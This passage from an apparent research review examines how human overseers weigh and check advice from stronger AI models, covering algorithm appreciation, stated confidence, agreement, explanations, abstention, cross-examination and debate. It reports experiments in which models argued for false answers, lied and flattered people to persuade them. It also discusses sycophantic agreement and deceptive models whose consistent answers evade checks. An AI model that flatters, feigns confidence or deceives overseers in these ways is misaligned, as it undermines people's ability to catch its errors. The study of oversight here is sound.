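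Jaquiery then tested whether people adjust their discounting to the risk of deception. Participants estimated the dates of events with help from two advisors that generated advice in the same way. The instructions described one as giving the best advice it could and the other as possibly trying to mislead them. Even when participants judged a piece of advice to be honest, they gave it less weight if it came from the second advisor (0.48, compared with 0.67 for the first). This unwarranted suspicion may have made their final estimates less accurate. Their average error fell by 9.7 years with the first advisor and 6.2 with the second, though a difference of that size could be chance in an experiment with 17 people.

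The experiment shows that a warning about dishonesty increases discounting, but not that people who haven't been warned discount for the same reason. The three explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the effect, but they have different implications for selecting overseers. If people discount advice because they overrate their own ability, an organisation should look for people who judge their ability accurately. If they discount it as a defence against dishonesty, those who discount heavily may make poor use of an honest advisor but be better protected against a dishonest one.

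### From algorithm aversion to algorithm appreciation

If people discount advice partly because human advisors may be dishonest, they should discount it less when it comes from a machine with no interests. For some years, the evidence seemed to contradict this. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, which *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) summarises as people relying less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

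Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that, across several experiments, ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The tasks included estimates about a visual stimulus and forecasts of how popular songs would be. Researchers asked to predict the result expected people to prefer human advice. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among people with forecasting experience. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

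Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed these data and found that both lay people and experts were more likely to adopt advice outright when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. This explains the extra weight given to algorithms, and it matters for accept-or-reject decisions. People who compromised did not move much further towards an algorithm than towards a person.

The two findings may differ because researchers were measuring different things. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suggest this for studies of feedback, which gave opposite results depending on whether people chose between two sources or revised an estimate after receiving advice. Someone can say she would rather consult a human and still move her estimate further towards the machine's. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for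 human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that which source people preferred did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

Two large meta-analyses measured attitudes to AI, so they are weaker evidence of how people weigh its advice than their size suggests. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were mildly averse to AI on average, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This aversion depends heavily on context and has been changing quickly. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants supported this. People usually favour AI in situations like that of an overseer checking a stronger model's factual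 answers.

Studies that measure how much weight people give to advice now mostly find algorithm appreciation, meaning that people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, set out to reduce algorithm aversion by mixing human and algorithmic advice, but found no aversion. They ran two preregistered studies under conditions that should produce it, with feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect. Participants still discounted identical advice less when it was labelled as coming at least partly from an algorithm.

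### Advice from language models

Language models are a harder case than a forecasting formula because people talk to them and may think of them as something like a person. In 2023, Zhang found no significant difference between the weight people gave to advice labelled as coming from an "AI chatbot" and the weight they gave to the same kind of advice labelled as coming from a human expert. Chatbots have since become better and far more familiar.

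In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked students in Japan to estimate how much of a news article was written by a human and how much by an older language model. The students gave more weight to GPT-4's estimates than to those of other students. They also relied more on expert linguists than on other students, but the comparison between linguists and GPT-4 gave different results in two rounds of the experiment. Fu and Hanaki suspect that people's beliefs about AI detection had changed between the rounds.

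They also measured separately whether a student took the advice at all and how far the student then moved. When advice was further from their first estimate, students were more likely to take it, but those who took it moved a smaller share of the way. This agrees well with the results from the capital-city distances. So distance from the overseer's own view is not simply a reason to reject advice, although the students who trimmed distant opinions might suggest it is. The number of advisors may matter, since those students had several to choose among and Fu and Hanaki's students had one.

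In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, 69 people played a city manager and made forecasts about municipal tasks. In some rounds they received two recommendations, one presented as coming from their organisation's AI and the other from a personal AI assistant. They gave some weight to both recommendations and about a third of the total weight to their own first forecast. That is more than someone who forecasts much less accurately than the AIs should give their own forecast, but the participants had little way of knowing how good the two systems were.

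Conversations about personal decisions rarely produce a first estimate, so researchers must measure influence in other ways. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Three quarters of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred a language model's advice to a person's, but then donated about the same as people who had received no advice. The first study measured self-reported behaviour, while the second measured donations of real money. Both results are reasons not to infer an overseer's decisions from what she says about AI.

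### Whether the weight is stable across tasks

If each person gave advice a characteristic weight, an organisation could measure that weight on an easy task and use it to predict the person's behaviour on a hard one. People are quite consistent within a single task. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, the weights that 50 participants gave to advice on different questions had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 would mean that the questions measured exactly the same thing.

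Schultze and colleagues compared two unrelated tasks, estimating distances between capitals and estimating people's body weight from photographs. Participants' average weight of advice on one task correlated with their average on the other at 0.49 in one study and 0.56 in the next. Squaring these correlations shows that the tasks share between about a quarter and a third of their variation. That is more stability than many laboratory measures have, but many people still resist advice on distances and follow it on body weight. Participants also did both tasks in one session, in the same format, with advisors of similar standing.

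In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, participants decided whether to trust advice during both stable and changeable phases. Most measures of advice-taking had a test-retest reliability below 0.5, compared with 0.61 for participants' overall accuracy. People may adjust their reliance to circumstances, as they should, and the measures are also noisy, so a single test of how readily someone takes advice is a poor basis for choosing overseers.

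Personality predicts how much weight people give advice even less well. Schultze and colleagues focused on agency, a trait that covers assertiveness, independence and belief in one's own competence. More agentic people took less advice in the first two studies (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17), but the correlation was not significant in the third, which was the largest and was preregistered. When the researchers combined all three studies, they still found a link. They also found signs that agentic people's first estimates were more accurate, which would justify some of their resistance to advice.

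Narcissism is also a weak predictor of how much advice people take. Schultze-Gerlach, in *The Complex Link of Narcissism and Advice Taking*, cites a meta-analytic correlation of −0.12, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the differences between people. In his own two studies, vulnerable narcissism was associated with taking more advice, while grandiose narcissism made no systematic difference. Antagonistic people took less advice only when the advisor could see how much they had taken. An overseer of an AI system may have no such audience, so even the small correlations found with human advisors may not apply.

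### What an average weight reveals

Suppose two overseers each initially disagree with an advisor on 100 two-option questions, and the advisor is right on 75. Both overseers switch to the advisor's answer 60 times, an average weight of 0.60. The first switches 57 times when the advisor is right and 3 times when it is wrong, and ends with 79 correct answers. The second switches without distinguishing good advice from bad, 45 times when the advisor is right and 15 times when it is wrong, and ends with 55 correct answers. An overseer who always deferred would have ended with 75.

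The average weight an overseer gives advice is more informative when it is extreme. An overseer who switches only 10 times can get at most 35 of these questions right, however well she chooses when to switch. One who switches 95 times will get between 70 and 80 right. So a very low weight on a reliably better advisor is strong evidence of poor oversight, but a very high weight shows only that the overseer does about as well as she would by always deferring, not whether she read the answers before accepting them.

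A moderately low weight is also ambiguous because it may come from someone who is stubborn or from someone whose first answers are good, and only her accuracy without advice can distinguish the two. Schultze (2025) points out that judges may also learn from advice and give better first estimates later, a benefit that the weight of advice does not capture. An overseer who has learned from the model could therefore need less of its advice on later questions and appear more resistant to it.

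Measuring how much weight people give to advice may also change that weight. Himmelstein and Budescu note in *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change* that people's final beliefs differ depending on whether they were asked for an initial estimate. Many overseers see the AI's answer before forming their own, so a weight measured in the standard way, by asking for an estimate first, may not describe how they decide.

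## Which signs of expertise overseers use, and when they fail

An overseer who can't judge an answer on its merits has to rely on signs of expertise. She can consider who is giving the advice, the advisor's track record, how sure the advisor sounds, whether the answer matches her own view, and how well the explanation reads.

A label such as "expert" and a track record describe the advisor, so they are the same for its right and wrong answers. An overseer can use them to decide how high to set her threshold for overriding the advisor, but they can't help her tell right answers from wrong ones unless she keeps separate records for different kinds of question. Stated confidence, agreement and explanations vary from answer to answer, so they could help her find the errors, but they are also the signs an advisor can most easily fake.

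### Labels and track records

A label is informative when someone who can check the advisor's work awards it and can revoke it, as with a medical licence. A well-regarded AI model's name is some evidence of its average performance, but because the name is the same on every answer, it doesn't help an overseer tell whether the model is more reliable on contract law or on Lojban.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments in which people relied more on AI systems that researchers had described as accurate. Simply believing that an advisor is an AI may matter less. In one of the paper's own experiments, some participants exchanged messages with another person without knowing whether it was a person or a machine, and 53 per cent guessed that it was an AI. Those who guessed "AI" and those who guessed "human"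 followed the advice about equally often, one group 51 per cent of the time and the other 47 per cent.

A track record is better evidence, and people act on it quickly. In three studies, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice, and in a fourth they measured how much people would pay for it. Participants quickly formed opinions of advisors and revised them asymmetrically, so an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

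It is reasonable for an overseer to give a strong advisor's errors more weight than its correct answers. Suppose an overseer is trying to tell whether an advisor is right 99 or 95 per cent of the time. A correct answer is only 1.04 times as likely from the better advisor, while an error is five times as likely from the worse one, so one error offsets about 39 correct answers. Nearly all the useful information in a strong advisor's record is in its errors, and an overseer who knows less than the advisor will often miss them.

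Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants could learn something about an advisor even when nobody told them the right answers. They answered questions about the dates of historical events, and each piece of advice came with a range. According to Jones and colleagues, the two researchers suggested three clues that participants could have used. A very wide range, such as 1100 to 2020, shows that the advisor has little idea. A guess can be absurd, such as 1450 for the signing of the US constitution, or close to what the participant half remembers, such as 1778. These clues work when the advisor is ignorant or the participant knows part of the answer. A stronger model's errors are seldom absurd, and a verdict of "enforceable" or "not enforceable" has no range.

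### Stated confidence

An advisor's confidence is informative to the extent that the advisor is right more often when it sounds sure. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, briefly showed 46 volunteers two boxes of dots and asked which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71 per cent of the time. The volunteers then heard one of four computer-controlled advisors say "I'm sure" or "I think" it was the left or right box, and answered again.

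Two of the advisors were right 80 per cent of the time, and the other two were right 60 per cent of the time. All four said "I'm sure" on half of the trials. At each level of accuracy, one advisor was always right when it said this, while the other's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

An advisor's accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness. The most informative of the four advisors was the one with 60 per cent accuracy and meaningful confidence. In every ten trials, it was sure five times and right each time, and unsure five times and right once. A listener who followed it when it was sure and picked the opposite box when it wasn't would have been right nine times out of ten. With any of the other advisors, a listener who used the same policy, or who always followed the advice, would have been right at most eight times.

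Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. In both groups, people were influenced more by accurate advisors and by advisors whose confidence was informative. They also rated these advisors as more trustworthy, although in the group without feedback the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. With 23 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of feedback, but it shows that people can learn something about an advisor without it.

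Confidence also sways people when it doesn't reflect accuracy. Van Swol and Sniezek, cited by Pescetelli and Yeung, found that people trust confident advisors more and let them influence a decision more. Among humans, this effect is limited because confident advisors lose credibility when they are caught being wrong. In mock trials by Tenney and colleagues, jurors discredited a witness who had been confidently wrong more than one who had been equally wrong but less sure. Sah and colleagues found that confident wrong advice counts against an advisor when feedback is easy to get, but that otherwise confident advisors have more influence whatever their accuracy.

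Few users of a stronger model can catch its confident errors. If training has also rewarded a confident tone, the model can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. That tone may also stop people from looking further. *Trust is a two way street* (2025) notes that decision-makers who trust their advisors are more likely to follow advice without examining it carefully.

### Agreement with one's own view

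People tend to think less of a source that contradicts them. Yaniv and Milyavsky describe an older experiment by Bochner and Insko in which people read a message recommending between zero and eight hours of sleep a night. As the recommendation became more extreme, readers came up with more counterarguments and tended to disparage the source.

There is some logic to this. If a judge is right with probability a, an advisor is right with probability b, and they err independently on two-option questions, then

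chance of agreeing = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A judge who is right 71 per cent of the time will agree more often with the better of two advisors. The judge will agree on about 63 per cent of questions with an advisor who is right 80 per cent of the time, and on 54 per cent with one who is right 60 per cent of the time.

But a weaker judge learns less about an advisor's accuracy from how often it agrees with her. A judge who is right 55 per cent of the time, like the participants in the law, medicine and Lojban study, will agree with a 75 per cent accurate advisor on 52.5 per cent of questions and with a 95 per cent accurate one on 54.5 per cent. She would need to ask each advisor about 5,000 questions to distinguish this gap clearly from chance. Even a perfect advisor would agree with her only 55 per cent of the time, so if she judged accuracy by agreement, she would think it barely better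 than chance.

Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people weight each agreement or disagreement by how sure they were of their own answer. If a judge is 80 per cent sure of her answer and the advisor disagrees, there is a 20 per cent chance that the advisor is right, assuming her confidence is accurate. If she was guessing, she learns almost nothing about the advisor from the disagreement. Weighting by confidence lets her discover that an advisor is better than she is, which she can't do by counting agreements. Suppose the judge who is right 55 per cent of the time overall can identify some questions on which she is right 95 per cent of the time. The two advisors would agree with her on 72.5 and 90.5 per cent of those, and about 35 questions with each would be enough to distinguish them.

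All of this assumes that the advisor's errors are independent of the participant's. In a second experiment with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately. One advisor was right about 60 per cent of the time but agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time, including on five out of six of their wrong answers, so its agreement should have made them slightly less confident. Another was right 80 per cent of the time but agreed on only 60 per cent of trials, mostly because it contradicted participants when they were wrong.

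Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisors who agreed with them, and the ratings showed no effect of accuracy. More accurate advisors did influence participants' answers somewhat more, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy affected the trust ratings much more, but participants still trusted an advisor who agreed with them more than an equally accurate one who disagreed.

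An overseer and a model that learned from the same sources will share some mistakes, and a model trained to please can make this worse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models can agree with users who state incorrect views. If a model endorses whatever the overseer has just said, it is equally likely to agree whether she is right or wrong, so its agreement is no evidence that she is right. She can avoid this fairly easily by not telling the model what she thinks before it answers.

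### Four experiments with helpful and unhelpful models

A conversation with a language model combines all of these signs. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people learn how much to trust the model by talking with it.

Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers had written questions that people tend to get wrong. In one, participants had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when somebody moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It falls, but only 19 per cent of students in a preliminary test answered correctly. Participants then discussed five of their questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered them again.

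In the first four conversations, the advisor built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched answers.

| Experiment | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
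| 1: model, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: model, participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: model, participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: model, participant sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: model, participant mostly sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human, participant mostly sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 students. The third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, so it is the best test of what feedback does. With feedback, participants followed the model that had been right far more often than the one that had been wrong (67 versus 21 per cent). Without feedback, they followed the one that had been wrong slightly more often (48 versus 38 per cent), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

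In the third experiment, the fifth piece of advice was false for everybody. Participants had been 95 per cent sure, on average, of the correct answer they started with, but 67 per cent of those who had learned from feedback that the model was reliable gave up that answer after seeing the advice. Their trust was reasonable given the model's record, but it made them easier to mislead.

Feedback did not fully protect people from a bad advisor. In the first experiment, participants who had just seen the model fail four times in a row still adopted its answer 61 per cent of the time on a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of participants would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

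The fourth experiment used adults recruited online and compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the model's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 65 per cent. The model had an advantage before it had any track record. When the advisor disagreed with a participant on the first question, the participant adopted the model's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 50 per cent. After four correct answers, the model's figure was 90 per cent, which wasn't a significant increase. A fairer but unplanned comparison suggests that a good record helped the model somewhat. Mostly, though, trust began high and fell when feedback exposed errors, much as Yaniv and Kleinberger's asymmetry would predict.

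A good record didn't significantly help the human advisors. Jones and colleagues suggest that the advisors' explanations may have undermined it. Human advisors made false statements in 35 per cent of the conversations in which they argued for the truth, while GPT-5 did so in about 5 per cent. One human advisor, for example, said that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". A listener could tell that the human had been right without understanding why.

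These results seem to contradict Pescetelli and Yeung, whose participants did learn without feedback. The design explains part of the difference. Each participant had initially answered two of the first four questions correctly. The helpful model agreed with those two answers, and the unhelpful model agreed with the two wrong ones. Because both models agreed equally often, on questions where participants felt about equally sure, participants couldn't use agreement to tell them apart. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, since 45 per cent of the answers they gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. People whose confidence is more accurate might be better at telling the models apart on more ordinary questions.

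Other features of the experiments also limit how well their results apply to overseers. The participants in the first three were psychology students from a university subject pool, and nobody in any of the four earned more for being right. Each experiment had only five short conversations with one model, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. A model that makes honest mistakes might sound different, and a stronger model usually isn't wrong every time. The 21 per cent figure came from an extreme record, and feedback would reveal far fewer errors by an advisor that is wrong once in 20 answers.

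Participants were also bad at working out why the model had been wrong. Those who had encountered the unhelpful model in the first experiment rated it almost equally likely that the model had erred by accident and that it had been instructed to mislead. The two call for different responses from an overseer, because an advisor that makes mistakes may be safe to use on other subjects, whereas one that is working against her may not be safe to use on any.

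### Fluent explanation and flattery

A good explanation is evidence for an answer if it is harder to write one for a false answer than for a true one, which seems to be the case for people. In the fourth experiment, human advisors persuaded 65 per cent of participants when arguing for the truth in the final conversation and 33 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. The model persuaded 78 and 63 per cent, a gap that wasn't quite significant. The model's smaller gap could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if a better arguer can make a false answer sound nearly as good as a true one.

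Whether an explanation helps also depends on how confident listeners are in their own answer. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points when participants were 90 per cent confident, and about 1 point when they were 50 per cent confident. Participants who were unsure, as an overseer of a stronger model often will be, found true and false explanations about equally convincing.

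Explanations increase acceptance. In the final trial of the third experiment, 17 per cent of participants who got only a one-line message naming the answer accepted it, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. All the answers they accepted were false. Park and colleagues cite earlier evidence that explanations can raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, and that agreeing with an AI's conclusion makes people examine its reasoning less.

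The explanations did contain evidence for anyone able to check it. The models made false statements in 94 per cent of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer and 7 per cent of those in which they argued for a right one. An overseer who recognised every false statement, and rejected any answer that came with one, would have had a d′ of about 3. But if her advisor were right 95 per cent of the time, then in every 100 answers she would reject about 5 wrong ones and about 7 right ones. She would do better to reject an answer only when the false statement undermines its conclusion. A model making an honest mistake may also make fewer false statements than these models did when they argued for wrong answers.

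Pleasantness was a worse guide. Jones and colleagues had an AI model label the tactics used in each conversation, after checking its labels against human ones. Flattery had the strongest link with success of the tactics they examined. When a model's first message flattered the participant, the odds of winning the participant over were about 2.5 times as high, even after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. This correlation may not be causal, because participants who already sounded persuadable may have attracted more flattery in ways the researchers didn't measure. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40 per cent of conversations and GPT-5 in 8 per cent.

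Training on people's ratings could reinforce what they like, which isn't always what helps them. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims, with optional advice written in eight styles. Explaining the logic step by step was among the styles associated with the largest gains in accuracy, but people most liked the style that offered plausible but tangential context. Each style covered only five claims, and no claim appeared in more than one style, so some of the difference may come from the claims. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that a rater's satisfaction measures how much an answer helped.

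### Right answers with wrong reasons

An overseer can also use an explanation to predict how the advisor will do on other questions. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, one question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth scaled down to the same size would be smoother. GPT-5 repeatedly argued for the right answer but gave a height for Mount Everest at that scale that was several times too large. The error didn't change the answer here, but an overseer who notices it learns that the model can get scale conversions badly wrong, which could change its answer to another question.

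Park and colleagues studied how people respond when only an AI advisor's recommendation, or only its reasoning, matches their values. They gave 121 participants a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's party or prepare for work. Three AI advisors responded to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and based its reasons on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared about less. The third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option.

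When participants chose which advisor they would ask about a similar decision, they picked the third, which disagreed with them, 40 per cent of the time. So people don't always prefer an advisor that agrees with them. The first and second advisors both recommended the option participants favoured, but for different reasons, and participants showed no clear preference between them, picking them 31 and 29 per cent of the time. They may have overlooked the reasons because they liked the conclusion, or they may have wanted to hear the other side.

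Participants no longer preferred the third advisor when they considered using the advisors for new tasks without seeing the advice first. Many then wanted no advisor at all, 12 per cent when they would only consult it and 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. The dilemmas had no correct answers, and "wrong" reasons were those based on values the participant ranked lower. The study can't show whether people would notice faulty reasoning behind a correct factual answer.

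### Advisors that abstain

A model that sometimes declines to answer gives the overseer another sign. If it declines mainly when it would have been wrong, its remaining answers deserve more trust. Suppose a model would get 90 of 100 questions right, but abstains on ten, six of which it would have got wrong. It gets 86 of the remaining 90 right, or about 96 per cent. For the overseer's overrides to improve accuracy on those 90 questions, her catch rate has to exceed 21.5 times her false override rate, compared with 9 times if the model had answered all 100.

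*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how abstention affects people's willingness to follow advice. Its 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions with an AI advisor and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. One group received advice on every decision. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions, and the instructions said the AI would advise when it judged its input beneficial.

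Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among the participants who rated their own financial expertise highest, those whose advisor had earlier abstained accepted the advice 53 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those who had received advice every time. Among the other participants, the figures were 68 and 73 per cent, a difference that could be chance. For the self-rated experts, abstention mainly prevented a decline in acceptance. Those who received advice every time accepted less and less of it, although it was always sound.

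Abstention reduced the mental effort that self-rated experts reported but didn't increase their confidence in the AI's recommendations, so it doesn't seem to work by making the AI look more discerning. Wolczynski and colleagues think that people get tired from repeatedly reconciling advice with their own views and that abstention gives them a rest, but the effort ratings account for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

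The abstentions were random and the advice was never wrong, so the experiment measures whether participants accepted advice but can't measure whether they could tell good advice from bad. Participants had been led to think that the AI chose when to answer, and nothing in the session could have shown them that it abstained at random. An overseer could be misled in the same way, and should ask for evidence that a model abstains on the right questions before treating its willingness to answer as a sign that the answer is correct.

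### Working without feedback

Feedback is also scarce in ordinary use. Wolczynski and colleagues note that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out. An overseer of a stronger model may also be unable to recognise the right answer, even when she has time to look for it.

The overseer can still get some feedback by thoroughly checking a random sample of answers, using outside sources or a specialist's help. If she checks 60 and finds no errors, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the model is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time on questions of that kind. She needs a separate sample for high-stakes decisions, where errors may be more common. Questions she already knows the answers to take less work to check, but they test the model only on subjects she knows.

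An overseer should write down any errors she finds. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, participants who got no feedback often resisted the unhelpful model in the early conversations, while it was building its record. When a model disagreed with them in those conversations, it persuaded them 81 per cent of the time if its answer was true and 48 per cent if it was false. Yet in the final conversation they trusted the unhelpful model as much as others trusted the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. A written count of suspected errors would make that conclusion harder to avoid, and checking a few would show whether the suspicions were justified.

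An overseer who can't check any of a model's answers has no good way to tell the right ones from the wrong ones, and a confident tone or pleasant manner won't help her. For routine decisions, her best policy is to rely on other people's tests of the model and accept its answers. When a wrong answer would do serious harm, she should postpone the decision or pass it to someone who can check.

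## How overseers catch a stronger model's errors

An overseer can sometimes check an answer that she couldn't have worked out herself. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked people which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ in one word, *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other, so someone who knows no Lojban can compare them by looking up those two words, even though she couldn't write the translation herself.

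She can look for openings like this by questioning the model, reading arguments for both answers, or searching outside sources. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the reliability of such a check by how often it passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. A careful overseer makes fewer mistakes in carrying out a check, but if it passes false claims even when she does everything right, she needs a different check.

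### Questioning the model

In the study on law, medicine and Lojban, a tutorial taught participants how to cross-examine GPT-3.5, the model they were overseeing. After making a mistake, GPT-3.5 tended to give later answers that fitted it, so the tutorial recommended resetting the conversation, which wiped the model's memory of its earlier replies, and asking again. Participants could leave out the answer options, put each option as a separate true-or-false question, or take one fact from a long explanation and ask about it alone. They could also ask about terms and background facts before asking for a verdict, so that a wrong verdict wouldn't influence how they read the facts. They were not allowed to use search engines or other outside sources.

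Each of the 192 participants had one question on which GPT-3.5's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of them still answered it correctly. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or did both. In another 20, GPT-3.5 simply argued for the right answer this time, probably because its answers varied with wording and chance. Six participants learned nothing useful and presumably guessed, four seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one already knew the answer, and one broke the rule about outside sources.

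So questioning accounts for success on only about a fifth of the wrong answers. The catch rate across all 72 wrong answers was 37.5 per cent, which, combined with the overall score of 71 per cent, implies a false override rate of about 18 per cent. To beat deference, participants needed a catch rate more than three times their false override rate, but theirs was only about twice as high. Their d′ was about 0.6. All of these figures are rough because GPT-3.5 sometimes switched sides between the initial test and the conversation.

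### Errors that stay consistent

GPT-3.5 and the version of GPT-4 in the second study are several generations old, and looking for contradictions may work less well on newer models. If a model gives a particular answer in 60 per cent of fresh conversations, any two conversations will contradict each other 48 per cent of the time. If it gives that answer in 98 per cent of them, two will contradict each other only about 4 per cent of the time, whether the answer is true or false.

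Asking a model the same question again exposes answers it is partly guessing at, but rarely exposes a falsehood it has learned firmly. Developers can remove some of the errors that change from one answer to the next by having the model answer several times and keeping the most common answer. The overseer would then be left mainly with errors that repeating the question doesn't reveal.

Recchia and colleagues expect the tactic to fail against a competently deceptive model too, because its answers would stay consistent. Resetting the conversation may not help much, since whatever leads a model to mislead in one conversation probably applies in the next. Asking about a single fact without mentioning the larger question might still work if the model can't infer what the fact is for. But the overseer has to know which facts the answer depends on, which is hard in an unfamiliar subject.

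### Reading arguments for both sides

Half of the participants in the GPT-3.5 study read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before questioning it. Since only one answer was right, at least one argument had to contain a mistake. The tutorial warned participants that finding a mistake in one argument didn't prove the other answer right, because both arguments could be faulty.

When GPT-3.5's initial answer was wrong, participants who had read arguments for both sides were more accurate than those who had read no arguments. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Over all questions, those who had read both sides scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance. Those who had read both sides also moved less towards the model's answer in general, so part of the benefit may come from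 being more willing to reject its answers, not from being better at telling which ones are wrong.

An overseer who is readier to reject an advisor's wrong answers may also reject more of its right ones. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges in place of people. According to Recchia and colleagues, hearing both sides made those judges more accurate when the advisor was wrong but less accurate when it was right. Recchia's human participants showed no such loss. But if an advisor is right 95 per cent of the time, losing one percentage point of accuracy on its right answers would cancel a gain of 19 points on its wrong ones.

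### Searching outside sources

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time, more money and internet access. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, for $17.50 a question. For each one, they estimated how likely each answer was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes on research, recording their screens, before giving a final probability. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. The freelancers couldn't question GPT-4, and the rules banned other AI tools.

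Some of the freelancers, chosen at random, also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. Those who got the list scored 73 per cent, and the others scored 74 per cent. Despite their research, neither group scored better than it would have by accepting every answer.

The guidance seems to have done slight harm among the first 67 freelancers. The difference disappeared among the other 39, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Specialists who reviewed the suggestions thought only about 40 per cent were likely to help a non-expert. For the funeral sentence, one suggestion was to check the translation of the opening words, which are the same in both options. The guidance also made freelancers less inclined to move towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but not when it was wrong, which is the opposite of what a check should do.

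After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been after just reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became surer of the final answer whenever they found support for any claim in it. A wrong answer to a legal question may state the facts correctly, cite a real rule and then misapply it. An overseer who looks up the rule will find that it exists and may count this in the answer's favour, although the mistake is in how the rule was applied. She would learn more by looking for a fact that would be different if the other answer were right.

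The freelancers had some ability to tell when GPT-4 was wrong, since they moved less towards its answer in those cases. But they didn't move away from it, which they would have had to do to catch its errors.

### One advisor or two

Most experiments with human judges compare two-advisor debate with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for an answer that the researchers assign and that is wrong half the time. Both of Recchia's studies instead used open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it favours and is usually right.

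*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with human judges and mostly human advisors, who stood in for future AI systems that argue well. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both judges and advisors. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories that only the advisors could read. Advisors could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies.

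When GPT-4 replaced the human advisors, debate had no advantage over consultancy (judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy). GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges at the time, and they were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

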